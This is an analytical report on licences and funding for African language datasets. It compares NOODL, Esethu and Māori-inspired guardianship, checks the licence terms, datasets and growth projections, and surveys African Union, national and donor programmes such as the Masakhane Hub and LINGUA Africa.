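Under the NOODL licence, a developing country is any country that the World Bank doesn't class as high-income (Tarkowski, 2026, *noodl An experiment in equitable data licensing*). That included China in April 2026, so Alibaba could use a NOODL dataset on the same terms as a start-up in Kampala, while a volunteer-run charity in Lisbon would owe a benefit. Tarkowski, whose analysis the Mozilla Foundation commissioned, criticises China's inclusion because the country has some of the biggest AI companies. Seychelles is also a difficult case, because it is in Africa but the World Bank classes it as high-income.

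The rule for individuals is less clear. Koros and Ogonjo write that the free terms are for people who are both citizens and residents of a developing country. Neither a Kenyan doctoral student in Edinburgh nor a British nurse who has settled in Kisumu meets both conditions. Okorie and Omino describe the group more loosely, as users "in or from" Africa and developing nations, which would cover both of them. The definition also allows for people it doesn't explicitly cover, so a provider could probably give either of them the free terms.

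Licences have included special terms for poorer countries before. Creative Commons had a licence with its own definition of "Developing Nation", but retired it in 2007. The text is still available in ScanCode LicenseDB.

Under NOODL, the provider of the dataset decides what benefit to ask for. Okorie and Omino suggest money, access to computers, or a partnership in which the people who made the dataset also work on the products. Because the licence does not set the benefit in advance, a company has to ask the provider what it owes before it starts work, whereas it can download a CC BY dataset and use it immediately.

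Under NOODL, a company owes the benefit before it uses the recordings. This gives the licence one clear legal advantage over share-alike terms, which may not extend to a trained model.

The duty also falls on researchers. A linguist in Edinburgh who wanted to measure Dholuo vowels would owe something unless the provider waived the duty. A South African team, Marivate, Dzingirai and colleagues (2025), released *Mafoko*, a collection of specialist terms, under NOODL. The team seems to read the duty more narrowly, since it mentions negotiated terms only for outsiders' commercial use.

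### Who receives the benefit?

Under NOODL, the benefit goes to the dataset provider, usually a university or company. Omino said in the talk that the licence ensures the community benefits from the negotiation. But according to Tarkowski, the designers have in mind a community process for choosing the benefit and haven't written it into the licence.

The designers also offer the African Dataset Creation Split Sheet, a form on which contributors record what they did and agree on percentage shares at the start. This could turn a vague promise of benefits into a definite obligation to pay. If a company paid $10,000 for a dataset with 59 speakers and the sheet assigned them half, each would receive about $85. If the whole $10,000 went to the roughly five million people who speak Dholuo, each would get a fifth of a cent, so a language community would do better to spend the money on something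 it can share, such as a dictionary.

The sheet is optional, though. A university that doesn't use it could spend the whole payment on its own staff without breaking any of the terms that Koros and Ogonjo describe.

### Can a Kenyan company sell its app in Kenya?

According to Okorie and Omino, users in Africa and other developing countries may use NOODL data commercially only outside those countries, so they can't sell products made from the data to members of their own community.

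If that is right, a start-up in Kisumu could sell a Dholuo dictation app in London but not in western Kenya, where most Dholuo speakers live, so the app would have almost no customers.

The licence probably contains no limit on sales. Tarkowski, who examined the legal text, reports that it has no general restriction on commercial use. CIPIT lists the duties of developing-country users as sharing under the same licence, crediting contributors and keeping the data within developing nations, and doesn't mention sales. Koros and Ogonjo do include the limit, but they cite an explainer from Okorie's research group for it, while they cite sections of the licence for most other terms.

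Even so, the start-up has a problem, because an investor's lawyer who looked up NOODL would find an article by its designers stating that the company can't sell at home. Omino has also described the terms in a third way, in which African developers get the data under CC0, developers in countries such as Brazil get a Creative Commons licence, and very large technology companies have to negotiate. That description doesn't match NOODL, which requires Africans to give credit and share alike, although CC0 has no conditions, and which distinguishes users by country rather than size.

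The limit is understandably meant to keep speakers from having to pay for products built on their own voices. A company could give its app away in Kenya and charge customers abroad, or a donor could fund the app. But few start-ups have such customers or donors.

The licence's effect on competition could be even worse. Okorie and Omino write that users in rich countries have "the same obligation" as those in developing countries and must also provide a benefit. If that obligation includes the limit on sales, nobody may sell a Dholuo product to Dholuo speakers. If it covers only share-alike, Google could provide a benefit and sell in Kisumu while its local competitor couldn't. The licence's designers could remove the doubt by publishing one sentence confirming that companies in developing countries may sell anywhere.

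The duty to keep data within developing nations is better documented, and it can hinder local firms too. According to Koros and Ogonjo, anyone who shares the data with a recipient elsewhere must first verify where that recipient is. A Kenyan team that had corrected the transcripts in a NOODL dataset couldn't just post them publicly on Hugging Face, and a small company would have to consider this duty before hiring a contractor in Germany. The provider isn't bound in the same way. Mafoko's makers put their collection on GitHub, Zenodo and Hugging Face, where people in any country can download it.

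### Esethu and the test of an African company

Lelapa AI, a South African company that builds language technology, developed the Esethu licence with Way With Words, a transcription company. *Esethu* means "ours" in isiXhosa. During the consultation on NOODL, Lelapa had argued that NOODL should distinguish between Africa and everywhere else, because developing countries also differ from one another in power.

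*The Esethu Framework* (Rajab, Aremu and colleagues, 2025) describes the two parts of the licence. Research and other non-commercial use is free for everyone under CC BY-NC-SA. A company that wants to use the data commercially has to request a separate agreement and pay a fee, which the owners waive for African entities. An African company therefore pays nothing but still has to ask, and the owners can refuse because the licence states that they "may permit" commercial use.

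Rajab and colleagues found it hard to define an African company. They settled on two tests, and a company has to pass only one:

1. It is registered in an African country and has its headquarters there.
2. It operates outside Africa, but its largest shareholding is African.

The table applies these tests and NOODL's terms to some examples. All the users are companies with commercial plans, except the university.

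| User | NOODL | Esethu |
|---|---|---|
| Start-up registered and run in Nairobi | Free | No fee, with an agreement |
| Large South African bank | Free | No fee, with an agreement |
| Start-up in Brazil | Free | Fee |
| Alibaba | Free | Fee |
| Scottish university doing research | Owes a benefit | Free |
| Nigerian founders' start-up, registered in the United States | Probably owes a benefit | Depends on its shareholders |
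| Kenyan subsidiary of an American company | Unclear | Apparently no fee |

Suppose the start-up registered in the United States has three Nigerian founders with 20% each and an American investment fund with 40%. The American fund is the largest single shareholder, but the Nigerian founders together own 60%. "Largest shareholding" could refer to either stake, and if the founders sold more shares to the fund, the company could lose its exemption just as it started to grow.

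Foreign-owned subsidiaries are a bigger loophole. An American company could register a firm in Nairobi, give it a local head office and ask for the waiver. Lelapa and its partner could refuse, or take the parent company's shareholders into account in the commercial agreement. They would also need a rule for an African start-up that trains a model under the waiver and is then sold to a foreign company.

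Neither licence's terms depend on how rich the user is. A South African bank gets free access under both, although it could pay far more easily than a start-up in Brazil or Lisbon. If the concern is unequal resources, a fee based on annual revenue would address it better than a geographic test. It would be harder to administer because the owner would have to check accounts. But companies usually know their revenue, and the exemption threshold could be set high enough to cover nearly all African start-ups.

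### In what sense is the data "ours"?

Rajab and colleagues write that ownership and licensing remain with the native-speaking communities. The extracts they publish from the commercial agreement give these powers to two contracting parties, presumably Lelapa and Way With Words. One of them, Party A, receives the money from commercial use and must spend all of it on producing more isiXhosa datasets or, if both parties agree, on other African languages.

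Another clause requires the parties' contributions to any datasets they create together later to be original and indivisible. This resembles the usual legal test for joint authorship, so the clause is probably meant to make the two parties joint owners of the copyright.

An isiXhosa speaker can therefore hope for paid recording work when fees come in, but the extracts give her no power to set the price, turn down a customer or see the accounts. If Party A misspent the money, the other party to the contract could complain, but she probably couldn't, because she didn't sign it.

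The duty to reinvest is still valuable, and it is stricter than anything in the published summaries of NOODL. A company that promises to spend all its licence income on new recordings can't treat that income as profit. Rajab and colleagues also say they paid the speakers a fair rate for the original recordings. The arrangement would come closer to its name if elected speakers had seats on a committee that sets the fees, or if contributors had a right to inspect the accounts. Neither change would slow research, because research use is already free.

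### Ten hours of isiXhosa

Rajab and colleagues tried out the licence on the Vuk'uzenzele isiXhosa Speech Dataset (ViXSD), ten hours of recordings of four women and four men reading from a South African government magazine. Most recorded on laptops at home, and children and animals can sometimes be heard. Some read the numbers in English until the team asked them to use isiXhosa.

To check that the recordings were useful, the team fine-tuned MMS, Meta's multilingual speech recogniser, on nearly eight hours of audio from four of the speakers. On the test recordings, its word error rate fell from 35.6% to 31.0%, and its character error rate from 6.6% to 5.2%.

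The test set has only 40 minutes of speech from two people, or roughly 2,600 words, so the improvement amounts to about 120 fewer errors. The 31.0% is also the best of three versions trained for different lengths of time, which scored between 31.0% and 33.5% on those recordings. All three made fewer errors than the original model, so the data probably helps, but a test on two people is too small to show how much it would help isiXhosa speakers in general.

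The error rates are a test of the recordings and would have been the same under CC0. To test the licence, we would need to know how many companies asked for a commercial agreement, how much they paid and how many hours of speech the fees bought, but Rajab and colleagues report none of these figures.

### From 10 hours to 893?

Rajab and colleagues offer a projection rather than figures for actual income. They assume that licence fees start at 1% of the cost of the original dataset each month and rise by 20% every quarter, and that the team spends all the money on new recordings. They estimate that the dataset could then grow from 10 hours to 893 within a year, with 700 speakers and four full-time transcribers.

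The arithmetic doesn't support this. With three months in each quarter, total revenue as a share of the original cost is

$$3 \times 0.01 \times (1 + 1.2 + 1.2^2 + 1.2^3) \approx 0.161$$

A year's fees would cover about 16% of what the first ten hours cost, enough for about 1.6 more hours at the same hourly cost.

More generous assumptions make little difference. If the fees rose by 20% every month instead of every quarter, they would total about 40% of the original cost and buy four hours. If they rose quarterly but also grew in proportion to the dataset, the dataset would reach just under 12 hours. Rajab and colleagues describe the growth as roughly fifty-fold, but an increase from 10 hours to 893 is 89-fold, so their own figures are also inconsistent.

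The team doesn't publish what ViXSD cost. African Next Voices cost the Gates Foundation $244 an hour. At that rate, ten hours would cost $2,440, and the year's licence fees would be $393. To grow from ten hours to 893 on those fees, the team would have to produce each new hour for about 45 cents, but the Kenyan speakers alone earned $16 an hour. Later hours cost less than the first ones, but the savings aren't large enough to bring the cost down to 45 cents.

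A reinvestment scheme could still work on a smaller scale. At $244 an hour, 100 new hours would cost $24,400, which three foreign companies could cover with fees of about $8,000 each. But researchers and African companies pay nothing, so the scheme depends entirely on finding those three customers.

### Guardians instead of owners

Both African licences draw partly on the work of Māori in New Zealand. Te Hiku Media, a Māori organisation, created the Kaitiakitanga licence for its language data. *Kaitiakitanga* means guardianship. The organisation looks after the data for the people it came from, and the benefits should go back to them. Tarkowski quotes Te Hiku Media's argument that by simply making its data open, "we further allow ourselves to be colonised digitally". Rajab and colleagues also name Māori licences as an inspiration.

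A guardian can judge each request by its purpose, so it doesn't need to define who counts as African. It can lend recordings to a Scottish university with a good plan for schoolbooks and refuse a company in Nairobi that wants to imitate voices. It can also revise its view of what is useful as the technology changes, which is hard to do with a licence that has fixed categories.

The drawback is that the licence depends on a guardian that speakers trust and that has the staff to read requests and follow up on promises. Te Hiku Media is a Māori organisation that builds its own speech tools, so it keeps some of the benefit even if no outsider pays. No single body could claim the same role for Hausa or Swahili, although an organisation could act as guardian of a particular set of recordings.

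Ghana NLP keeps something close to guardianship over its translation datasets with a more familiar licence. It releases them under CC BY-NC-SA and requires written permission for commercial use, according to *GhanaNLP Parallel Corpora* (2026). It also forbids military use and the removal of cultural or dialectal references. A start-up in Accra and Google both need permission to use the data commercially, but Ghana NLP can grant it to the start-up for free and charge Google.

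NaijaVoices takes a similar approach with a collection of everyday speech in Ibọnọ and Obolo, two languages of southern Nigeria. *Everyday Interactions in Ibọnọ and Obolo Languages* (Mozilla Data Collective, 2025) lists 11.3 hours of recordings from 20 speakers, free for academic, educational and personal use.

This route avoids most of the problems of defining an African company, and lawyers already know the licence. But local companies get no guarantee. A start-up that asks Ghana NLP for permission depends on a quick, favourable answer, whereas under Esethu an African company knows in advance that it won't have to pay.

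New licences also make it harder to combine datasets. Mafoko brings together South African lists of specialist terms, but its makers had to keep a list of 100 robotics terms separate because that list's CC BY-NC-SA licence isn't compatible with NOODL. Esethu also uses CC BY-NC-SA for research, so a South African student who wanted to publish a dataset combining NOODL term lists with the ViXSD transcripts would probably have the same problem, even though both licences were meant to help people like her.

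### What if a company ignores the terms?

If an American company trained on NOODL recordings and gave nothing back, the provider would have to prove two things to win in court: that it owns something the company needed permission to use, and that the company used it. The provider would also have to pay for the case and might have to fight it abroad.

Ownership rights are fairly strong for recordings but weak for facts about a language. Omino explains that whoever makes a recording generally owns the copyright in it. But copyright doesn't cover the fact that a Dholuo word means "maize", or that a vowel sounds a certain way. Mafoko, for example, has two Tshivenda translations of "register", *ridzhisitara* in mathematics and *redzhistara* in elections. Mafoko's makers may have rights in the collection as a whole, but they can't stop a company from using those two words. Even with recordings,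 a company could argue that the law where it operates allows training without permission.

If a company has to accept a contract before it downloads a dataset, it has promised to follow the conditions even if copyright doesn't protect the material. But a contract binds only those who agree to it. If a student accepts the conditions and then posts the files on another site, a company that finds them there has promised nothing, and the provider has only a copyright claim against that company, if copyright protects the material.

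Detecting breaches may be the hardest part of enforcing a licence. A speech recogniser trained on thousands of hours of audio shows no obvious sign that 50 of those hours came from Kisumu. Okorie and Omino acknowledge that once a dataset is public, its owners may be unable to trace people who break the terms, "let alone proceed against" them. They suggest that governments set and enforce a standard for how AI developers use other people's data.

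NOODL's penalty is also mild. A user who breaks the terms loses the rights granted by the licence but regains them by fixing the breach within 30 days. A company could therefore use the data without asking and provide the benefit only if someone noticed. Unless the provider also claimed damages for the earlier use, the company would be no worse off than if it had asked first.

Licences influence careful users. Omino recalls that Masakhane's researchers asked lawyers whether they could use JW300, the large collection of Jehovah's Witnesses' translations. The lawyers said no because the website's copyright notice excluded text and data mining, and the researchers gave up the collection. The restriction affected them because they had asked about it. A large company with a legal department may be just as cautious, especially if it publishes a list of its training data, as Meta did, but a company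 that keeps its sources secret has less reason to be.

Request forms help a little, because the owner knows who has the data. Tarkowski describes the Mozilla Data Collective, a platform for sharing datasets, as one of several projects that deliberately add extra steps like these so that owners keep more control. The extra steps affect students as well as companies.

### The trial at Maseno University

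The most thorough trial of NOODL took place in western Kenya, where researchers at Maseno University worked with Dholuo speakers. Lilian Wanzare, who also led the Kenyan part of African Next Voices, directed the work. The dataset's contributors attended workshops on intellectual property and on how the available licences differ, and chose NOODL themselves.

Mozilla Data Collective's *DhoNam* (2025) describes a dataset of 51 hours of sentences read aloud by 59 adults, none over 60. The team recorded them on smartphones in October and November 2025 and released the dataset in December. Before they consented, contributors learned which licence the team would use, which does not happen in many open projects.

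The NOODL licence requires users in rich countries to provide a benefit first, but the dataset's page only encourages them to form partnerships. The page suggests apps for learning Dholuo, translation software, scholarships and projects that create jobs, but doesn't specify an amount or a minimum. Because the licence leaves the provider to specify the benefit, a company could argue that it hasn't been asked for anything definite.

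Other terms conflict. NOODL allows people in developing countries to share the data with one another, but anyone who downloads DhoNam must agree not to reshare it. The page lists training synthetic voices as an intended use but forbids models that imitate the speakers. A developer could perhaps build a voice that blends many speakers, but it would be safer to ask first.

Tarkowski wrote in April 2026 that NOODL had been applied to a single dataset. There were at least three:

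| Dataset | Released by | Contents | What the makers ask of outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafoko | University of Pretoria | About 25,000 entries in South African languages | Negotiated terms for commercial use |
| DhoNam | Maseno University | 51 hours of Dholuo | Partnerships that help contributors |
| DataTrust Africa | Amara Hub, Uganda | Over 350 short radio clips in English | Contact if interested in collaborating |

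The two larger ones have close ties to the licence's designers. The Pretoria group that made Mafoko helped draft NOODL, and Omino's centre supported the work at Maseno. Such ties don't guarantee that a team will use the licence. Marivate and colleagues released their Swivuriso collection under CC BY, even though they praise NOODL and Esethu as more ethical approaches in the paper that presents it.

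The licence is meant to protect African languages, but all the clips in the Ugandan dataset so far are in English. Amara Hub plans to add Acholi, Lango and other local languages. According to Mozilla Data Collective's *DataTrust Africa* (2026), the radio stations still own the original audio, and any access fees cover the cost of processing. Such fees would keep the project running, but none of the money would go to the people heard on the radio.

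### Has anyone been paid?

Neither the DhoNam page nor Tarkowski's analysis reports that a user has provided money, computers, scholarships or anything else under NOODL, and Rajab and colleagues don't report any income from Esethu. This is weak evidence that the licences have failed, because DhoNam was only four months old when Tarkowski wrote and companies may keep their agreements private. But the central promise of both licences, to return benefits to speakers, is still untested.

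The contributors at Maseno did gain a say in how others may use their voices, and they learned how licences work. Many people in language technology were using open licences without fully understanding them, as Okorie found when asking workshop participants to choose a licence for an imagined dataset.

Okorie and Omino hope that communities will come to see how valuable their data is and bargain accordingly. Dholuo speakers will find it hard to keep the price up, because companies can already get more than ten times as much Dholuo speech for free as the 51 hours in DhoNam. Mozilla Data Collective, which also hosts DhoNam, offers 120 hours under CC0 in *Common Voice Scripted Speech 23.0*, though volunteers have validated only 30 of them. The Kenyan part of African Next Voices has another 528 hours of unscripted Dholuo under CC BY.

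When a language has no free alternative dataset, the data's owners have a stronger bargaining position but fewer customers. NaijaVoices' 11.3 hours of Ibọnọ and Obolo may be hard to replace, but few companies are likely to be planning products in either language. A community licence has the best chance of earning money from data that companies want and can't find elsewhere, such as Dholuo conversations between nurses and patients. Even then, a company could pay speakers to record similar conversations. At $244 an hour, 50 hours would cost about $12,000, so the community couldn't charge much more than that for the same amount of speech under any licence.

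## What have governments and funders done?

Foreign foundations and technology companies have paid for most of the large open collections of African speech, including African Next Voices and WAXAL. African governments have mostly written policies, though a few have begun to collect data. Public money and grants can start a project that a community licence can't, because a licence brings in no money until it has a customer. But funders can also choose the languages, the licence and the people who do the work.

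### What the African Union recommends

The African Union's (AU's) *AU Data Policy Framework* (2022) covers data of every kind, including language data. According to *African Union Data Policy Framework*, a summary by the law firm Michalsons, the AU recommends that states let data flow across the continent, protect personal data and ensure that people share fairly in the benefits.

The African Union's Data Policy Framework probably does not require states to carry out its recommendations, although Michalsons writes that it does. Future of Privacy Forum's *The African Union's Data Policy Framework* describes high-level principles for making policy. Speakers at a panel covered in Digital Watch's *Open Forum #14 Data Without Borders?* treated the Framework as a guide and said that countries were struggling to implement it. The legal database AfricanLII files it as a policy under soft law, meaning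 rules that guide states without binding them.

The *Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2024), which the African Union's Executive Council adopted in Accra, warns that AI models in English threaten the continent's linguistic diversity. It recommends investing in language technology for "local and indigenous African languages", using AI to preserve those languages, and supporting the digitisation of low-resource ones.

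The language recommendations are not binding and don't specify a sum, a deadline or a list of languages. In a press release, the African Union describes the whole strategy as guidance. The recommendations appear in a chapter on gender equality and inclusion, while the chapter on datasets covers open data and regional data pools but doesn't mention languages. A ministry could therefore follow the datasets chapter fully by releasing its maps and weather records, without adding any data in Hausa.

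The AU leaves it to member states to turn the strategy into national plans. The AU's timetable allots 2025 and 2026 to writing those plans and raising money, 2027 to a review, and the years from 2028 to the core projects, so it is too early to blame the strategy for producing no language data. But it would be fair to expect governments to have assigned the job to an agency and given it a budget by the end of 2026.

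The AU says African governments and companies should provide most of the funding for AI in Africa, so that the continent controls its own systems. It admits that African companies have invested very little so far, and it also plans to approach foreign donors.

### National strategies

The AU also surveyed national policies in mid-2024. This is how it described five of the countries most active in language technology:

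| Country | AI policy | National data strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Kenya | In preparation, with AI treated alongside other new technologies | Not listed |
| Nigeria | In preparation | Drafted |
| Ghana | In preparation | Drafted |
| Rwanda | Published in 2023 | Drafted |
| South Africa | In preparation, with AI treated alongside other new technologies | Drafted |

Kenya has since published a strategy of its own, in March 2025.

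Six countries had a separate AI strategy at the time of the survey: Algeria, Benin, Egypt, Mauritius, Rwanda and Senegal. Only Egypt's entry lists language processing as a priority. Rwanda's priorities were skills, open and secure data, better public services, responsible use of AI and a role as "Africa's AI lab". Its government also set up a Centre for the Fourth Industrial Revolution to help public bodies use AI. The entries give no budgets, and each is only a paragraph long, so the full plans may contain more about languages.

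National AI strategies have been a poor guide to where people collect language data. Volunteers had recorded 2,260 hours of Kinyarwanda for Common Voice about two years before Rwanda published its AI policy. Kenya had no separate AI strategy in 2024, but organisations based there won five of the 26 grants in LINGUA Africa, the largest recent funding round described here by number of projects. Organisations in Algeria, Benin, Egypt and Mauritius, which had strategies, won none.

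Benin's 2023 strategy calls for a national data infrastructure, but the catalogue compiled by Adjovi and colleagues still has only about 36,000 words of usable text for Fongbe, one of the country's main languages. A strategy might still produce results later, and a single funding round is a small sample. Kenya probably leads because its universities and companies already had experience with such projects.

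### What public programmes have produced

Senegal's telecommunications ministry, the organisation AI Hub Sénégal and the French embassy collected and annotated more than 210 hours of speech in Wolof, Pulaar and Serer, according to allAfrica's *Plus de 210 heures de données vocales collectées en trois langues nationales* (2026). About 150 hours are for speech recognition and 60 for synthetic voices. The partners also built models and have put the recordings, models and tests on Hugging Face for anyone to use.

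If the partners divided the hours equally, each language has 50 hours for speech recognition. Judging by the Makerere experiments, that is enough to build a recogniser for simple Serer commands, but not for free conversation.

Serer speakers probably gain the most from each hour, because there is so little earlier work on their language. Mbaye and colleagues cite a survey of more than 1,900 papers on African language technology that found 32 on Wolof and almost none on Serer. The survey found just as little on Joola, Mandinka and Soninke, the three national languages that the project leaves out. Mandinka has more than a million speakers, so number of speakers alone doesn't explain which languages were left out.

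A ministry official presented the recordings as part of Senegal's digital sovereignty, although a foreign embassy was one of the partners. African Next Voices cost the Gates Foundation $244 an hour. At that rate, 210 hours would cost about $51,000, which most governments could pay without an embassy's help.

Nigeria's government went further and released a national language model, N-ATLAS, in September 2025. It covers Hausa, Igbo, Yoruba and Nigerian-accented English. According to Diplomatic Courier, Rwanda is also working on models that include local languages. N-ATLAS is best compared with models that a Nigerian ministry could already download or rent, such as Google's Gemma. If N-ATLAS answers Hausa questions less accurately than Gemma, Hausa speakers would be better off with Gemma, though Nigeria would still have gained engineers who know how to train a model. Running both models on AfroBench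 would be an inexpensive way to compare their accuracy.

In June 2026, the World Bank launched an initiative in Malawi, with support from the Gates Foundation, to bring Chichewa into AI models (Whitehead, 2026, *World Bank and Gates Foundation Launch Initiative to Bring Chichewa Into AI*). Chichewa is the Malawian name for Nyanja, a language in which safety filters often fail.

South Africa, unlike most of the other countries, has a permanent, state-funded centre for this work, the South African Centre for Digital Language Resources (SADiLaR). The centre also sponsors events, and its 2026 sponsorships include a national South African Sign Language competition held at a library in the small town of Koster. The competition is not itself a source of training data, but it may attract signers who would later agree to be filmed. The bigger advantage of a permanent centre is that it can maintain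 a dataset after the project that created it runs out of money.

In October 2026, Togo asked citizens to contribute texts, recordings and translations for models in its languages, according to *Africa's AI challenge* (Barker, 2026). This is the cheapest method of collecting data, but as with Common Voice, much will depend on whether someone organises the volunteers.

A government that records its citizens' speech also needs to convince them that it won't use the recordings against them. Chair (2026), in *Linguistic Diversity*, warns that better language technology lets states and companies monitor speech in languages they previously couldn't understand. This risk applies to any good speech recogniser, whoever pays for it, but a state can also use its police to act on what it learns.

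### Schoolbooks, broadcasts and public contracts

Governments already hold a lot of text. In its AI strategy, the AU recommends that they make inventories of their data and release much of it. It cites a 2019 count of 25 African countries with open data portals and calls this a third of the continent, though 25 is closer to half of the AU's 55 members. Its examples of open public data are mainly maps and transport data, which are no use for translation.

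Radio archives would be far more useful for speech technology, but they are hard to release. The AU's recommendation on data sharing covers only non-personal data, and callers to phone-in programmes can be identified by their voices. Broadcasters may also expect payment, as South Africa's did.

Schoolbooks look like an easier source of text. According to Mbaye and colleagues, by 2017 the ELAN programme had introduced 35 national languages alongside French in 2,500 schools across 12 countries. Books for these schools should follow the official spelling, which web text often ignores. Two 100-page books in Fongbe, with 200 words on each page, would add 40,000 words, more than doubling the text that Adjovi and colleagues found outside the Jehovah's Witnesses' website.

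Publishers may own the rights to existing schoolbooks. A ministry could avoid this with new books by asking for an open licence when it commissions them, before the publisher has set a price. Senegal's education ministry could do this, since its bilingual programme still lacks textbooks. It is also exploring how AI could help fill that gap. If a model writes the Wolof books, someone will have to check them closely, because children and later models would otherwise learn its mistakes as standard Wolof.

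Public contracts could create demand as well as data. For example, if Malawi's health ministry wanted an automatic phone line for questions about pregnancy, it could require the line to work in Chichewa and Tumbuka, test each bidder's system on recordings the bidder has never heard, and pay in full only if the error rate is low enough. Companies would then have a paying customer for Tumbuka speech technology, and the ministry would know how often the system failed before patients relied on it.

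It is hard to decide what error rate to require. Given the error rates Awobade and colleagues found, a ministry that set the limit at 15% everywhere would get no valid bids for most languages, and one that set it at 40% would get a phone service that works badly. Requiring a human operator wherever no system meets the limit would avoid both outcomes, but the cost would grow with the number of languages.

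The test also has to contain the words callers use. Devex reports that a South African group building an HIV chatbot for girls and women found that LLMs didn't recognise a common word for a sexually transmitted disease in men. The ministry's doctors could easily have left that word out of a formal test.

### The donors and the Masakhane Hub

Donors have funded African language data in small rounds for several years. The Lacuna Fund began in July 2020 with $4 million for datasets in agriculture, health and languages worldwide, according to the Rockefeller Foundation. In 2023 the Gates Foundation chose 50 AI projects in low- and middle-income countries for grants of up to $100,000 each. Of these, 29 were from Africa, according to Research Professional News' *Projects aim to build large language models*.

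In February 2025 a group that included the Gates Foundation and donors from Germany, Britain and Canada pledged $10 million for African languages. Zameer Brey, a Gates Foundation official, told Devex that about 40 languages would need $50 million over four years, or $1.25 million each.

Much of the new money now passes through the Masakhane African Languages Hub. The Masakhane research community's foundation in Kilifi, Kenya, runs the Hub, and Chenai Chair, whose warning about surveillance appears above, is its director. The Hub plans datasets, models and services in more than 50 languages.

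The Gates Foundation's *Masakhane Research Foundation* (2025) records a grant of $4,998,785 over 40 months. Google's *Supporting the future of AI Research in Africa and globally* announces $3 million from Google.org, the company's charitable arm. Together these come to about $8 million, or $160,000 for each of 50 languages, which is roughly an eighth of Brey's estimate. Britain's foreign ministry and Canada's International Development Research Centre also support the Hub's work, so the full total is higher.

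The Hub distributes money through calls for proposals. It shortlisted 93 applicants from 22 countries in its 2025 call and made four awards, according to Sierra Leone Telegraph's *Masakhane Hub announces funding to bridge the AI gap* (2026). A second call, in January 2026, offered money for work on speech in 18 languages, for combined image, text and speech datasets in 40, and for studies of how models perform in everyday use.

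Only non-profits, social enterprises and research institutions based in Africa or with a presence there could apply to the January call. A fundsforNGOs listing gives the selection criteria as fit with the Hub's aims, likely benefit to languages and society, technical feasibility, community involvement, and plans for ethics and for keeping the project going afterwards.

According to the same listing, winners must release everything under open licences such as CC BY. But CC BY can't guarantee two principles that the Hub sets out in Research ICT Africa's *Architecting African linguistic sovereignty*: that users should keep strictly to the purposes contributors agreed to, and that the value should go mainly to Africa.

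The Hub could reply that a strict licence would also shut out African students, or that the Hub can share the benefits in other ways, such as fair pay. Both replies are reasonable, but contributors should know which promise the licence backs up and which depends on the Hub's goodwill.

The Hub's main target is hard to assess because the Hub doesn't define when a person counts as empowered. It aims to "empower one billion Africans" with AI in their languages by 2029, though the Research ICT Africa article gives the date as 2030. The $8 million works out at less than one cent per person, which might be enough if companies use the data to build popular services. Project Echo, one of the Hub's projects, has a checkable target of benefiting 20,000 women.

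### LINGUA Africa

In May 2026 the Hub, Microsoft, the Gates Foundation and Google.org opened a larger call, LINGUA Africa. They received more than 800 applications from 64 countries and announced 26 winners in August at the Deep Learning Indaba in Lagos, according to Brittle Paper's *Masakhane Names 26 Grantees for LINGUA Africa* (2026).

Microsoft's *LINGUA Africa Open Call* gives the usual upper limits, which applicants could exceed if they had a good reason. The last column shows how many hours of speech the cash would buy at $244 an hour.

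| Type of project | Cash | Computing credits | Speech the cash would buy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creating data | $50,000 | $50,000 | 205 hours |
| Building models or tools | $100,000 | $100,000 | 410 hours |
| Services in health, farming and other fields | $250,000 | $400,000 | 1,025 hours |

Most awards must be well below the highest limit if the launch figure is a good guide. Tech Economy's *Microsoft, Partners Launch $1 Million+ ‘LINGUA Africa Open Call’ Initiative* (2026) puts the whole programme at over $1 million. If the total were exactly $1 million in cash, the average award would be about $38,000. The Masakhane African Languages Hub lists "compute only" as one of two kinds of support, so some winners get no cash.

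The credits pay for time on Microsoft's and Google's own cloud services. They suit a team that wants to train a large model, but they can't be used to pay transcribers. If a language has too little data to need much computing, $50,000 in credits could be worth much less to the team than $10,000 in cash. A team that builds a service on free credits also has to start paying when the credits run out, and moving the service to another company's cloud takes work.

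The rules favoured projects that involved speakers and several institutions and could benefit fields such as health, farming or education. Organisations outside Africa could apply but, where relevant, needed real partners on the continent. Start-ups were eligible, unlike in the Hub's January call. All winners must contribute openly licensed resources. A main dataset released under a licence that charges companies in rich countries, as NOODL does, would probably not meet that condition.

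It isn't clear who made the final choice of winners. The Hub says it leads LINGUA Africa. But in its list of winners, Microsoft thanks the Hub, the Gates Foundation and Google.org for their "support throughout the evaluation and selection process", which reads as if Microsoft ran the selection. Each partner may be overstating its own role. The partners could clear this up by publishing who scored the applications and how they settled disagreements.

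The selection did not favour non-African applicants much. African applicants submitted 85% of the applications, and 21 of the 26 winners (81%) have African addresses, including a Kenyan office of the World Health Organization. The other five are in the United States, France and the United Arab Emirates.

### Fifty languages out of 2,144

Microsoft counts more than 50 languages, dialects and sign languages in the 26 projects. Excluding Hausa dialects, there are about 50, or 2% of the 2,144 languages in *Ethnologue*. The table lists some of them, with the number of projects that name each one. In the table, Fula includes Pulaar and Pular.

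| Language | Projects |
|---|---|
| Swahili, Chichewa (Nyanja), Dholuo | 5 each |
| Hausa, Wolof, Kinyarwanda | 4 each |
| Amharic, Fula, Kikuyu, Luganda, Somali, Twi | 3 each |
| Igbo, isiZulu, Bambara, Awngi, Tjwao | 1 each |
| Fongbe, Serer, Chokwe, Nuer, Vai | 0 |

Swahili already had the most resources of these languages, and Dholuo has hundreds of hours of openly available speech recordings. Chokwe and Nuer, which have very little text, receive no support from these efforts.

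The number of projects doesn't show how much money each language gets, though. A university in the United Arab Emirates plans farming advice in ten languages, so even the maximum cash grant of $250,000 would leave $25,000 for each. Injibara University in Ethiopia can spend its whole grant on Awngi, and is compiling text and speech in the language for primary schools. Other winners work on Doma and Tjwao, or on Tanzanian Sign Language. Companies would be unlikely to pay for these projects, which is a good argument for donor funding.

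Overlapping projects may also record the same things twice. Five winners are working on Chichewa, for health, farming, legal advice and local news, and the World Bank has its own initiative. The open-licence condition lets each team use what the others release, but this helps avoid duplication only if teams know one another's plans before they start recording. At least ten of the 26 projects deal with health, so a shared list of medical terms in Chichewa or Luganda would be an obvious first step.

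Microsoft also reports that more than 500 million people in 47 countries speak the chosen languages. This figure counts the people who might one day benefit and doesn't measure whether the projects succeed.

### Does foreign money mean foreign control?

Chair tells people who wonder why language diversity has become popular to "follow the money". She argues that technology companies used to ignore African languages and now see new markets in them. She questions the industry's motives even though the Hub she directs takes $3 million from Google's charitable arm.

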